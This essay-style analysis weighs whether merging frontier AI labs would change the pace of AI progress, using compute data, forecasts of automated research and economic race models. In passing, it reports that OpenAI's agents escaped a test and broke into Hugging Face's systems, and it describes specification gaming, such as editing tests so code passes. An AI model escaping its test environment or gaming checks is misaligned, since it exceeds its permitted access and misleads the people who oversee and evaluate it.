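The two Chinese companies had far less revenue and devoted a much larger share of their compute to research. But higher revenue does not necessarily leave less compute for research. Anthropic's revenue multiplied between early 2025 and mid-2026, yet the share of its compute used to serve customers fell from 40% to under a third in the first half of 2026, according to figures Downing reported. Anthropic spent more on research compute in those six months than in all of 2025.

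Customers pay for the chips they use and for some of the research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in 2025 from $2.7 billion of compute spent on serving customers, though it calls its estimates somewhat speculative. Each dollar of that compute therefore brought in $1.67, leaving 67 cents that could go towards research. If price competition had forced Anthropic to sell at cost, it would not have had that 67 cents.

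That calculation only works if the lab can buy more chips. During a shortage, each chip used to answer customers' questions is one fewer for research, and the lab can't use the money it earns to replace it until more are available. OpenAI made this kind of choice in its code red, which Simo said had increased the resources devoted to ChatGPT. Improving a product for its present users is not always the quickest way to a more capable model. Dylan Patel expects the balance to move back towards training as AI systems take over more of the research.

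### Other explanations for fast progress

AI has improved quickly while the labs have competed, but other things, including the supply of chips, were changing too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and each unit of computation has become cheaper. Some of this would have happened with a single AI lab, since Nvidia and other chip companies also compete with each other. The rest is partly a result of the labs' own race to buy chips, and that part should be counted as an effect of rivalry.

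Better methods are another explanation for faster progress. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dated the change to April 2024. On a separate measure, the length of tasks a model can complete, growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when labs developed reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

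Rivalry also fits the dates fairly well. Progress at the frontier was slow during the year in which nobody could match GPT-4, and sped up soon after Claude 3 Opus overtook it. But the speed-up came in April, only two months later, which was too soon for OpenAI to have responded with new research. OpenAI could have anticipated Anthropic's advance. It is equally possible that labs had found a better method, which also made it easier for them to catch up with each other.

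The race with China is the hardest explanation to separate from domestic rivalry. It is also the most important one when considering a merger, because the race would continue after the labs merged. Even a single American lab would have had Chinese competitors a few months behind it. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

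To isolate the effect of domestic rivalry, researchers would need to compare similar work with and without a close American competitor. For example, Google might unexpectedly overtake OpenAI in coding but not in image generation. If OpenAI's coding research then sped up compared with its image research, rivalry would be a likely cause, since both kinds of research use the same chips and many of the same methods. Watzinger and Schnitzer used this kind of comparison to study the break-up of the Bell System. Researchers could repeat the test after Chinese releases of similar quality to see whether labs respond as strongly to a foreign rival as to an American one.

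The researchers would also have to check that OpenAI had not just moved people from images to coding, as it moved them to ChatGPT during its code red. They would need to know when a lab first achieved a result internally, because release dates can change even when the pace of development doesn't. Labs keep most of this information secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how labs divide their compute, which would help. Even a good study would show only what happens when one of several rivals gets closer or falls back, which is a much smaller change than having no rivals at all.

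### Labs that would slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and it could verify this, according to an article in Lawfare. Anthropic added that a real slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to take part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The same week, Altman said in an interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).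 In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stopped.

By September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was writing that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collects his remarks and similar ones. If the speakers mean what they say, rivalry is making them go faster than they would otherwise choose, and their remarks are more direct evidence about effort than any release date.

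Some critics doubt that Anthropic's offer to slow down is sincere. Outlook Business quotes David Sacks accusing the company of warning about disaster and then racing ahead anyway. It also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called the offer a rhetorical move before Anthropic's share sale, about an option the company did not plan to take. An offer that depends on every competitor agreeing is easy to make when agreement is unlikely. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out most of the slowdown unless the whole industry joins in.

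Individual labs have slowed down, but only briefly. OpenAI paused some of its model training after its AI agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that such pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Companies may fear that an agreement to slow down would break competition law, and a Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages them from working together on safety.

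A merger would remove the need for an agreement between American labs. If the same people ran the merged project and still held these views, they could deliberately slow down, and the country would reach a given capability later even if the project had more compute and wasted none of it. But Anthropic's condition also covers foreign labs, so an American merger would meet only part of it. Bessent's answer suggests that the government, which would control the project, would not accept the rest.

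## Whether automated research removes the incentive

Rivalry speeds up research partly by making people hurry. If AI systems did most of the research, there would be fewer people to hurry, and merging the labs might slow research less than it would today.

It is mostly right that competition speeds up research partly because researchers work harder when they have rivals, and that AI systems need no prize, pay or fear of losing to keep working. But it doesn't follow that a merged project, which would have the pooled compute, would lose nothing by having no rival once research is automated, because somebody still has to decide how much research the AI systems do.

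### How much depends on researchers' effort

Researchers seem to work faster when they have rivals. Hill and Stein estimated that competition made biologists finish protein structures about 20% faster, and the most skilled programmers in Boudreau and colleagues' software contests did better against more competitors. But some of the largest effects of rivalry do not require anyone to work harder. In the race models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, two rivals succeed much sooner than one firm because they buy more research.

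Greenblatt's formula, in which progress depends on both research labour and research compute, can show how automation would change the balance. Suppose a merged lab's staff work 20% less hard than before, or that they work as hard as ever but their leaders cut research compute by a third, for example from 60% of the total to 40%. If research is automated, the cut in compute also reduces the amount of AI labour, because AI researchers run on the same kind of chips as the experiments.

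| Who supplies the research labour | People work 20% less hard | Leaders cut research compute by a third |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 12% slower | 17% slower |
| AI systems 90%, people 10% | 1% slower | 32% slower |
| AI systems only | No change | 33% slower |

On these assumptions, automation makes researchers' effort matter much less and their leaders' choices matter about twice as much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes smaller returns to compute, so that research speed rises only with the square root of research compute, even after AI systems have automated machine learning engineering. The same cut would then slow research by 18%, and leaders' choices would matter about as much as they do now.

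The table also assumes that people and AI systems can do each other's work. If they can't, people may hold up a project even when they do little of the work. Suppose AI systems finish their part so quickly that 80% of a project's time is spent on people reviewing results and choosing the next experiment. If those people work 20% less hard, their part takes 25% longer, and the whole project takes 20% longer.

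As for the second step, an AI system doesn't have to be paid a bonus to run another experiment, but someone has to train it to do careful work, and that training can go wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, includes a check for "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means satisfying the literal terms of a task in a way that defeats its purpose, such as editing a test to make a program pass. A lab whose AI researchers did this might believe it was advancing faster than it was. It would discover the mistake when a rival produced a better model, so competition could still provide useful information about AI researchers even though they need no motivation.

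### The people who allocate

Company executives or national project officials would still decide how much to invest, what share of compute to use for research, which ideas to fund and when to pause.

Gan's model leaves out researchers' effort. It covers the period from when AI systems can do machine learning engineering to when they surpass human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses only what share of its compute to devote to research. Labs choose a high share partly because arriving earlier improves their chance of winning a commercial prize, and partly because each bears only some of the catastrophe risk that its speed creates. Three racing labs take 18 months to get through this period, but would take 69 if they chose the share that was best for them jointly. A single owner of all three would face much the same choice as the labs do jointly, apart from any gain from pooling their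 resources. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into research, so these figures are not evidence about how real labs behave. But the model does show how rivalry could affect speed without changing how hard any researcher works.

Choosing between ideas may also become more important if AI systems can propose thousands of experiments a day, because there won't be enough chips to run them all. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a single funder keeps poor programmes going because it has already paid for the first stage. Such a funder could waste AI researchers' work in this way as easily as human researchers'.

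Slow approval holds research back proportionally more when the research itself is fast. Suppose a team works for 26 weeks between decisions that need approval, and that approval takes four weeks in a national project and one week in a lab with rivals. Each round then takes 30 weeks in the project and 27 in the lab, so the lab is about 11% faster. If automation cuts the 26 weeks of work to three, a round takes seven weeks in the project and four in the lab, so the lab is 75% faster. A well-run project could also give approval within a week, but it would have less incentive to do so.

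Automation also makes it easier to pause research. A lab that stops its human researchers still has to pay them, and some will leave for competitors. It can stop its AI researchers with one instruction, use the chips to serve customers, and restart the research later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written a second essay on pacing the frontier, which sets out what AI legislation should include and describes steps the company has already taken alone. An executive with these views can slow down only so much before the company loses customers to competitors. The head of a single national project could slow down more, unless the government refused to allow it out of fear of China.

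AI systems could take over some of these choices too. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) says that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next generations of Gemini. But people still decide how much compute the agents get and what the agents should achieve with it. Even if people handed over the whole budget, the pace of development would depend on the goal they set, including how they weighed speed against cost and safety. They would probably give speed more weight if they had a rival.

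### Why being first could be worth more

Automation may give rival labs more reason to hurry. If a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, a small lead can grow. If the pace of research doubles every four months and two labs follow the same path one month apart, the leader stays one month ahead, but each month contains more progress than the last. Measured at today's pace, the lead grows from about one month of progress to nearly nine after a year. Customers who barely notice the difference between two labs' models today might not consider the second-best model by then.

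A single owner would also want an advance sooner if it were more valuable. The table shows the average wait for an advance as its value rises, using the earlier race with yearly costs, in which two teams pursue one advance.

| Value of the advance | One owner, two teams | Two rivals that can buy more compute | Two rivals that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 200 | 15 months | 4 months | 9 months |
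| 400 | 10 months | 2 months | 9 months |

If rivals can buy all the compute they want, a bigger prize speeds them up more than it speeds up the single owner, because each has to beat the other. But they would have to spend 15 times as much on research when the prize is 400 as when it is 100. AI labs could not expand that much within a few months, because chips and data centres take time to build. If both rivals are already using all the compute they can get, a bigger prize does not make them faster, and the single owner becomes almost as fast as they are.

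Supporters of a merger have a better argument than the claim that AI systems need no motivation. If the supply of chips limits progress and the benefit of success is very large, even an owner without rivals will want to use nearly all of its chips. This argument works only if the owner believes the benefit is that large. A commercial lab might, but a government could decide that avoiding an accident mattered more than developing the technology a few months sooner.

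With compute fixed, developers can only go faster by moving it from one use to another. Gan's model splits all compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan also cites a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which finds that dividing development among more labs shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. That shift is limited if capability research already gets most of the compute. A lab that puts two thirds of its compute into capability research could raise that amount by at most half, and only by giving up its customers and safety work. It would become 50% faster if speed rises in proportion to research compute, or about 22% faster under Gan's square-root assumption.

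A lack of rivals could have a bigger effect in the other direction. If a national project cut its research share from two thirds to one fifth, research would slow by 70% under the first assumption and by 45% under the second.

Pooling becomes more valuable under automation too. In Greenblatt's formula, three to five times the compute makes research only 1.6 to 2.1 times as fast if the project doesn't also get the other labs' staff. If AI systems do the research, the extra chips can run more of them, and research becomes three to five times as fast. Gan's square-root assumption would give 1.7 to 2.2 times. Any forced merger carries a serious risk that the government gets the chips but loses many of the staff, and that loss would matter less once research was automated.

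Over several years, labs can order more chips and investors can pay for more factories, so compute limits progress less and rivals' stronger incentives matter more. But automated research could move so quickly that the race ends before much of that new supply arrives.

### When a growing lead ends the race

A lead that grows quickly may also make the other labs give up, as a follower two advances behind almost did in the earlier race with several steps. Compounding could bring labs to that point sooner, since investors might stop funding a lab only three months behind the leader if they expected that gap to become worth years of progress.

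Incentives would then be strongest while the labs were level and would weaken once one pulled clearly ahead. Like a merged project, the leader would have no close domestic rival, but it would have less compute because the other labs would still own or rent theirs.

The effect of a merger therefore depends on when it happens. Merging the labs while they are level would end a race in which each had strong reasons to hurry. If one lab had already pulled far ahead, a merger would give it the other labs' chips while removing very little competition. The leader might not need a government to arrange this, since it could rent the chips from labs that no longer had much use for them.

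No lab has yet pulled ahead like this on Epoch AI's index. However, the index covers released models, and a lab could be further ahead with unreleased ones.

### Secrecy and imitation

How long a lead lasts depends on the copying rate, and automation could change it in either direction.

Labs have more to hide when their methods for automating research are valuable in themselves. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines how far AI had sped up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. Some of these details were so sensitive that METR had trouble describing what was missing.

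Labs also use some models internally before anyone else can try them. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, the case that Anthropic has sped up depends on its internal models. Someone looking only at its public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Rivals can't imitate a model they have never used. A lab short of chips may also gain more from using its best model for its own research than from selling access, which would keep the model away from rivals for longer.

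Researchers who change jobs may take less knowledge with them if AI systems run most of the experiments. People who run experiments themselves remember which ideas failed and why, but with AI systems running them, more of that knowledge sits in the lab's files. Someone who stole those files could take much more of it at once than a departing researcher could remember.

Other changes make copying easier. A follower can train its model on answers from a rival's released model, which is called distillation. It can also use AI systems to work out the rival's training methods by testing many guesses. Anthropic has reported that, on one test, its models can now reproduce most published findings when given the papers' code and data. Working out a secret method is much harder, but testing each guess should cost less as AI systems do more of the work.

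A follower that imitates a released model does not get the newer model its rival is already using for research. Imitation can keep the follower a fixed distance behind, but to overtake its rival, the follower needs its own ideas or information from inside the rival's lab.

Theft could let a lab see a rival's work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and may be able to steal the model. American labs have to obey American law, so a Chinese rival could become able to copy faster than a domestic one. Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from but would attract more serious attacks, and does not know which effect would be larger.

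In the two-firm model behind the inverted-U, the effect of competition depends on how fast firms copy relative to how fast they do their own research. If automation doubled the pace of a lab's own research at the same cost, without speeding up copying, the effect of competition would be the same as if copying had become half as fast instead. The table begins with the earlier fast-copying example, in which ending collusion raised innovation by 24%.

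| How fast labs' own research becomes | Effect of ending collusion if copying does not speed up | Effect if copying speeds up equally |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as before | +24% | +24% |
| 1.7 times as fast | +7% | +24% |
| 5 times as fast | −6% | +24% |

Innovation gets faster in each case, and the table shows only the effect of tougher competition. If secrecy keeps copying slow while research accelerates, the labs move towards the part of the curve where tougher competition slows innovation. If copying keeps pace with research, competition helps as much as before. The model probably overstates the harm from slow copying, because leading labs in the model stop doing research until a rival catches up, while a lab whose lead was compounding would have good reason to continue.

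Very fast copying can also reduce innovation. With no collusion, total innovation in the same example rises from 0.72 to about 0.93 as the copying rate goes from 0.1 to 1, then falls to 0.59 at a rate of 3. The fall occurs because a lead that disappears almost at once is hardly worth winning. Similarly, Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace that suited them jointly. Gan adds that real open-source releases are far from this extreme, since they come late and labs keep some of their research private.

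It is unclear whether the copying rate is rising or falling. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months in 2026, which suggests that imitation still works well, but the comparison covers only released models. If labs are waiting longer to release their best models, the real gap could be growing while the gap between released models stays the same.

### Copies of the same model

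A lab can run thousands of copies of its best model as researchers. The copies all have the same training, so they may favour the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab using one model has a 30% chance of finding the idea behind a breakthrough within a year. Running four times as many copies raises the chance only to 40%, because most of the extra copies repeat what others have already tried. If four labs use four different models and work independently, the chance that at least one finds the idea is 76%, compared with 40% for a merged project that uses only one of the models.

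A merged project could keep all four models and have the same 76% chance of finding the idea as the separate labs. But pooling is attractive largely because the project could train one much bigger model, and it would give up much of that advantage if it divided its chips to keep four different models improving. One big model would be the better choice if it had more than a 76% chance of finding the idea. This is possible, since a more capable model should have ideas that none of the smaller ones would.

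Human researchers from different labs would bring different habits and opinions to a merged project and probably keep arguing for them for years. But a manager could replace four kinds of AI researcher with copies of one model in an afternoon, and might see this as an obvious way to save money.

Rival labs might be more alike than the example assumes. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, which cites Business Insider, some Google DeepMind employees may use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If one AI model became much better at research than the others and every lab rented it, four labs could have the same blind spots as one. Distillation would also make AI models more alike. Faster copying could therefore make tougher competition more useful, as in the two-firm model, but make each additional lab less useful as a source of new ideas.

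The single owner can partly compensate by giving groups of copies different instructions. This works well when people already know the possible approaches. It helps less when the breakthrough depends on an idea that neither the managers nor the model would think of.

### How far automation has gone

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report published in January, described a split between observers who thought fully automated AI research was on the way and others who saw only a mundane extension of existing tools. Most of the new evidence since then comes from Google and Anthropic, and it supports different conclusions.

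Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated but people remained involved.

Those findings are consistent with the amount of code that AI now writes at Google, because writing code is only one part of AI research and Google's developers still review what the AI writes. The Decoder reports that the AI-written share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%. Google also completed one complicated code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier, but a single task can speed up that much without a similar change in the whole research process.

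Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here covers AI systems that help people design, train and debug the next models, which is much weaker than an AI system designing its successor alone. Kavukcuoglu also credited it for a faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models launched between 13 October and 18 November (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

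Four versions of Gemini 4 that balance speed and depth differently don't amount to four research advances. An executive with new models to sell has a reason to make progress sound exciting, while a company writing a safety report on the dangers of automated research has a reason to play it down. Both accounts could also be true if AI now does more of the work but further progress is becoming harder, leaving the overall pace about the same.

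The evidence for a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks there between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

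Lifland and colleagues calculate that these estimates imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula supports this, since a lab with fixed compute would need 2.6 times as much research labour to go 1.7 times as fast.

Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. One possible reason for the drop is that the field as a whole has sped up less than Anthropic has. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and the question of what to research rarely has one. But the evidence that persuaded METR most is largely secret, so METR's case may be stronger than the public figures show.

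Anthropic considers progress "dramatically accelerated" if capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July, but agreed with the company that the catastrophe risk from them was low.

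Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. METR's report was the biggest influence on the forecast, so the forecast shares the report's uncertainties. If the forecast is right, labs that began merging now could spend most of the first year reorganising their human researchers just as those researchers' work was becoming less important. Even Google DeepMind took about eight months after its merger to release its first Gemini model.

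For now, competition still affects how hard researchers work, but their effort matters for less of the job than it did two years ago. It matters less for writing code and running routine experiments, but it still matters for choosing a direction and judging results, where a slow decision can leave thousands of AI systems working on the wrong thing. In one week of July, AI-driven research used only about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, so even the most automated lab that has published figures still depended heavily on its staff.

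The incentives for executives and investors have not weakened in the same way. Executives still choose how much compute to move from customers to research, and investors still decide whether to pay for next year's chips. Each decision now controls more research than it did when people wrote all the code. A merger today would remove much of the competitive pressure on both researchers and executives. If the merger came after AI did all the research, the lost pressure on researchers would be unimportant, but the project's leaders would still have no domestic rival to hurry them.

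## Models of an AI race that put numbers on speed

The leaders of a merged project would have to weigh reaching a capability sooner against the chance of a catastrophe. Several economists have recently modelled this choice for AI developers with and without rivals. Most of their models only show who goes further or releases earlier, but Gan's gives a time in months for each arrangement. In it, three racing labs take 18 months to get through the period before AI surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months if they jointly choose one research share for every lab (a "common rule").

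### How Gan's model works

A lab's capability advances at a speed of

research productivity × (research share × compute)^0.5.

In the model, research productivity rises tenfold over the period because better AI systems help with the research, and each lab's compute doubles every six months. Progress therefore speeds up, and racing labs take about 15 months to get halfway but only three more to finish. Halving the share of compute a lab uses for research, from 50% to 25%, delays its finish only from 18 months to 22, because the lab has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

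In the model, danger comes both from capable systems in use and from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Every lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research, and what it learns makes all later systems less dangerous. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety by the time it builds its most dangerous systems.

Besides the commercial prize, such as leadership of the market, labs have another reason to hurry, because profits are worth more if they come sooner. Gan shows that a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if such a delay at every lab would reduce the total danger by more than

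N·r + k·(N − 1)·s.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, k is how much a month's head start raises the odds of winning, and s is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because a lab that waits alone removes only its own part of the danger but gives up a whole month. The second term is the incentive to win the prize, which a lab can lose to any of N − 1 rivals.

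Gan sets r at 0.25%, k at 7.5% and s at one half, so the threshold for three labs is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. With one lab, the prize term is zero and the threshold is 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. A single owner would therefore keep waiting as long as another month cut the danger by more than 0.25 percentage points.

| Who sets the pace | Threshold per month | Research share | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
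|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, or a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 10.6% or more | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Five labs are no faster than four because both groups already put everything except the 5% for safety into research.

The single owner in this model is slow because it is cautious. It runs research as efficiently as any racing lab would, but it chooses a research share of 0.06%, which is close to a complete pause, and uses nearly all its chips to serve customers. When Gan allows the common rule to delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

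The three racing labs finish in 18 months because two motives multiply each other. The labs compete for the prize, and each ignores some of the danger that its own research adds. If arriving early did not affect who won the prize, they would take 55 months. If they still competed for it but each counted all the danger that its own research added, they would use 3.1% of their compute for research and take about 37 months.

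### How much depends on the assumed danger

The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. Gan also reports results for 25% and notes that the benefit of waiting is proportional to the cumulative danger, so readers can estimate how long a single owner would take if it thought AI was safer.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Time a single owner would take |
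|---|---|
| 75% | 69 months |
| 25% | 48 months |
| 10% | about 34 months |
| 5% | about 22 months |
| 4% | about 18 months |
| None | 14.6 months |

A single owner that put the danger at about 4% would choose the same pace that Gan assumes for racing labs. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the danger are 5% to 10%, though those researchers were not asked to assume development at full speed. If a single owner used those estimates, it would still be slower than the racing labs, but by months instead of years.

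The owner must also believe that waiting makes AI safer. If labs learned nothing from safety research, waiting would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing labs nor a single owner would slow down. An owner might also value early arrival more than Gan assumes. To match the racing labs at the 75% level of danger, it would have to lose about 8.3% of the project's value with each month of delay, 33 times Gan's figure. A government that expected AI to decide a war might think it was losing that much.

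### Other assumptions behind the numbers

The 18-month figure for three racing labs is an input to the model, also taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan fitted k to the assumed 50% research share, and at that value a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Three labs would take 29.4 months if the contest were half as decisive and 14.6 months if it were twice as decisive.

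For the main results, Gan also assumes that the total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each of three labs contributes a third of it and each of two contributes half. Gan gives the threshold for the case where each lab adds the same amount of danger however many others there are, too, and a merger has a considerably different effect in that case.

| Number of labs | Months if the total danger is fixed | Months if each lab adds the same danger |
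|---|---|---|
| One | 69 | 55 |
| Two | 27.7 | about 20 |
| Three | 18 | 18 |
| Four | 14.6 | about 19 |

If each lab adds the same danger, going from three labs to two delays AI development by only about two months, because closing one lab makes the industry safer and gives the other two less reason to wait. Removing the last rival still makes a very large difference.

The model also leaves out any effect of rivalry on labs' compute. If competition attracts investors, as it seems to have done for Anthropic, labs without rivals would have fewer chips. This matters less than the choice of research share. A lab that kept its 50% share but lost half its chips would be delayed by four months, the same as if it had halved the share.

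Arrival dates in the model are certain, so an industry gains nothing from making several independent attempts in the hope that one gets lucky. The model also has no foreign rival. If a Chinese lab were level with a merged American one and the same formula applied to both, N would be two and the period would be 27.7 months instead of 69.

### Adding the pooled compute

In Gan's model, each lab's compute stays the same when the number of labs changes, so going from three labs to one removes two labs and their chips. A real merger would give those chips to the national project. Gan's formula can show what happens if the project has three times the compute of one lab.

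| Research share of the merged project | Length of the period |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 months |
| 25% | 15.8 months |
| 16.7% | 18 months |
| 10% | 21 months |
| 1% | 37 months |

If the merged project still spends 50% of its compute on research, pooling saves five and a half months. The project is faster than one lab was until that share falls below 16.7%, because a third of the old share on three times the chips gives the same research compute. If research speed rose in proportion to compute, as in Greenblatt's formula once AI systems do all the research, the period at a 50% share would be about 10.4 months, and the break-even share would still be 16.7%.

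With more chips, the project would also choose to spend a smaller share of its compute on research. In Gan's model, progress and danger depend on the amount of compute spent on research, not on its share of the total. If an owner had chosen the best pace for itself and then received three times as many chips, it would cut the research share from 0.06% to 0.02% and still take 69 months. Two labs that absorbed a third lab would likewise still take 27.7 months.

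Pooling compute speeds up a project only if its leaders want to go faster than their present chips allow. An owner that saw no danger would use 95% of the pooled compute for research and finish in just under 10 months, compared with 14.6 months for the three separate labs. Under Gan's other assumptions, the merged project finishes sooner than the racing labs only if its leaders estimate the danger at somewhat below 4%, or if someone else sets the share of compute it spends on research.

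Extra chips could also help indirectly by improving safety research. Gan's model leaves this out because safety knowledge in it depends on the share of compute, not the amount. If the extra chips made safety research 25% more productive, a single owner would be willing to go faster and would finish in about 58 months.

### Dividing a fixed pool among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume a fixed pool of resources, which is closer to a merger of existing labs. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in disaster. When more firms share the pool, they shift resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. A merger would delay AGI and make it safer.

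They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In Gan's model, extra compute has no effect on an owner that is already going as fast as it wants to. One reason for the difference is that Gan's labs can use chips they don't need for speed to serve customers, while firms in the other model can use leftover resources only for safety.

Gan's formula gives a milder version of the fixed-pool result. If four racing labs shared the compute that three have now, they would take about 16 months instead of 18, because each would raise its research share to the maximum. Each lab beyond four would slow development, because every lab would have fewer chips and could not raise its research share any further to compensate. Five labs would take about 17 months and six about 18.

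According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms above a critical market size keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. Below the critical size, giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer and also makes it arrive sooner. Dziuda therefore suggests that a government could limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

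The UChicago Harris article also describes a less drastic policy than a full merger. A government would add a cautious public project and leave the private labs alone, which the researchers think could encourage those labs to be more careful. In Gan's model the effect is small. If one of three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. Those two would reach the technology after about 20 months, so a government that took over a single lab and ran it very cautiously would delay the technology by two months.

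### Safety work that doesn't slow the race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make the common assumption that a lab must give up speed to be safer. In their model, a firm cannot spend the same resources on both safety and speed. In Gan's model, by contrast, a rule that forces labs to do more safety work makes them faster.

When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, three racing labs increase their research share from 50% to 75%. They then finish in about 16 months instead of 18, according to the formula. Better safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous, so the labs move compute from customers to research. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but it would be 4% under a single owner with the same safety share.

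This assumes that labs earn nothing from serving customers during the period. A lab that needed the revenue could not take as much compute from customers, so some of the compute for additional safety work would come from research.

Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster.

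### Whether two rivals are worse than four

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. A single developer is the most careful, two are the most reckless, and each additional rival makes them a little more careful. In the model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning a contest, but the least restricted version may set off a catastrophe for everyone.

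This seems to contradict Gan, but the two models share a formula. In both, a developer's reward for going slightly further than its rivals is proportional to

((N − 1)/N) × w/(N + w),

where w is the value of winning compared with the value of surviving as a loser. With Gan's value for w, which is 3, this equals 0 for one developer, 0.30 for two, 0.33 for three and 0.32 for four. The reward is highest with two developers if w is less than 1, which means that they care more about surviving than about winning.

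The models give different results for additional rivals because danger works differently in each. In Polborn's model, danger depends only on the most reckless developer, so a developer that goes further than the rest is responsible for all the extra danger, however many rivals it has. In Gan's main case, each lab's share of the danger shrinks as more labs join, so restraint by any one of them achieves less. In both models, the largest change comes when a lone developer gets its first rival.

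Polborn's model has no dates, and its players choose restrictions instead of speed. It supports Gan's ranking of one owner against several only to the extent that careful developers are also slow.

### Rivals that hold back

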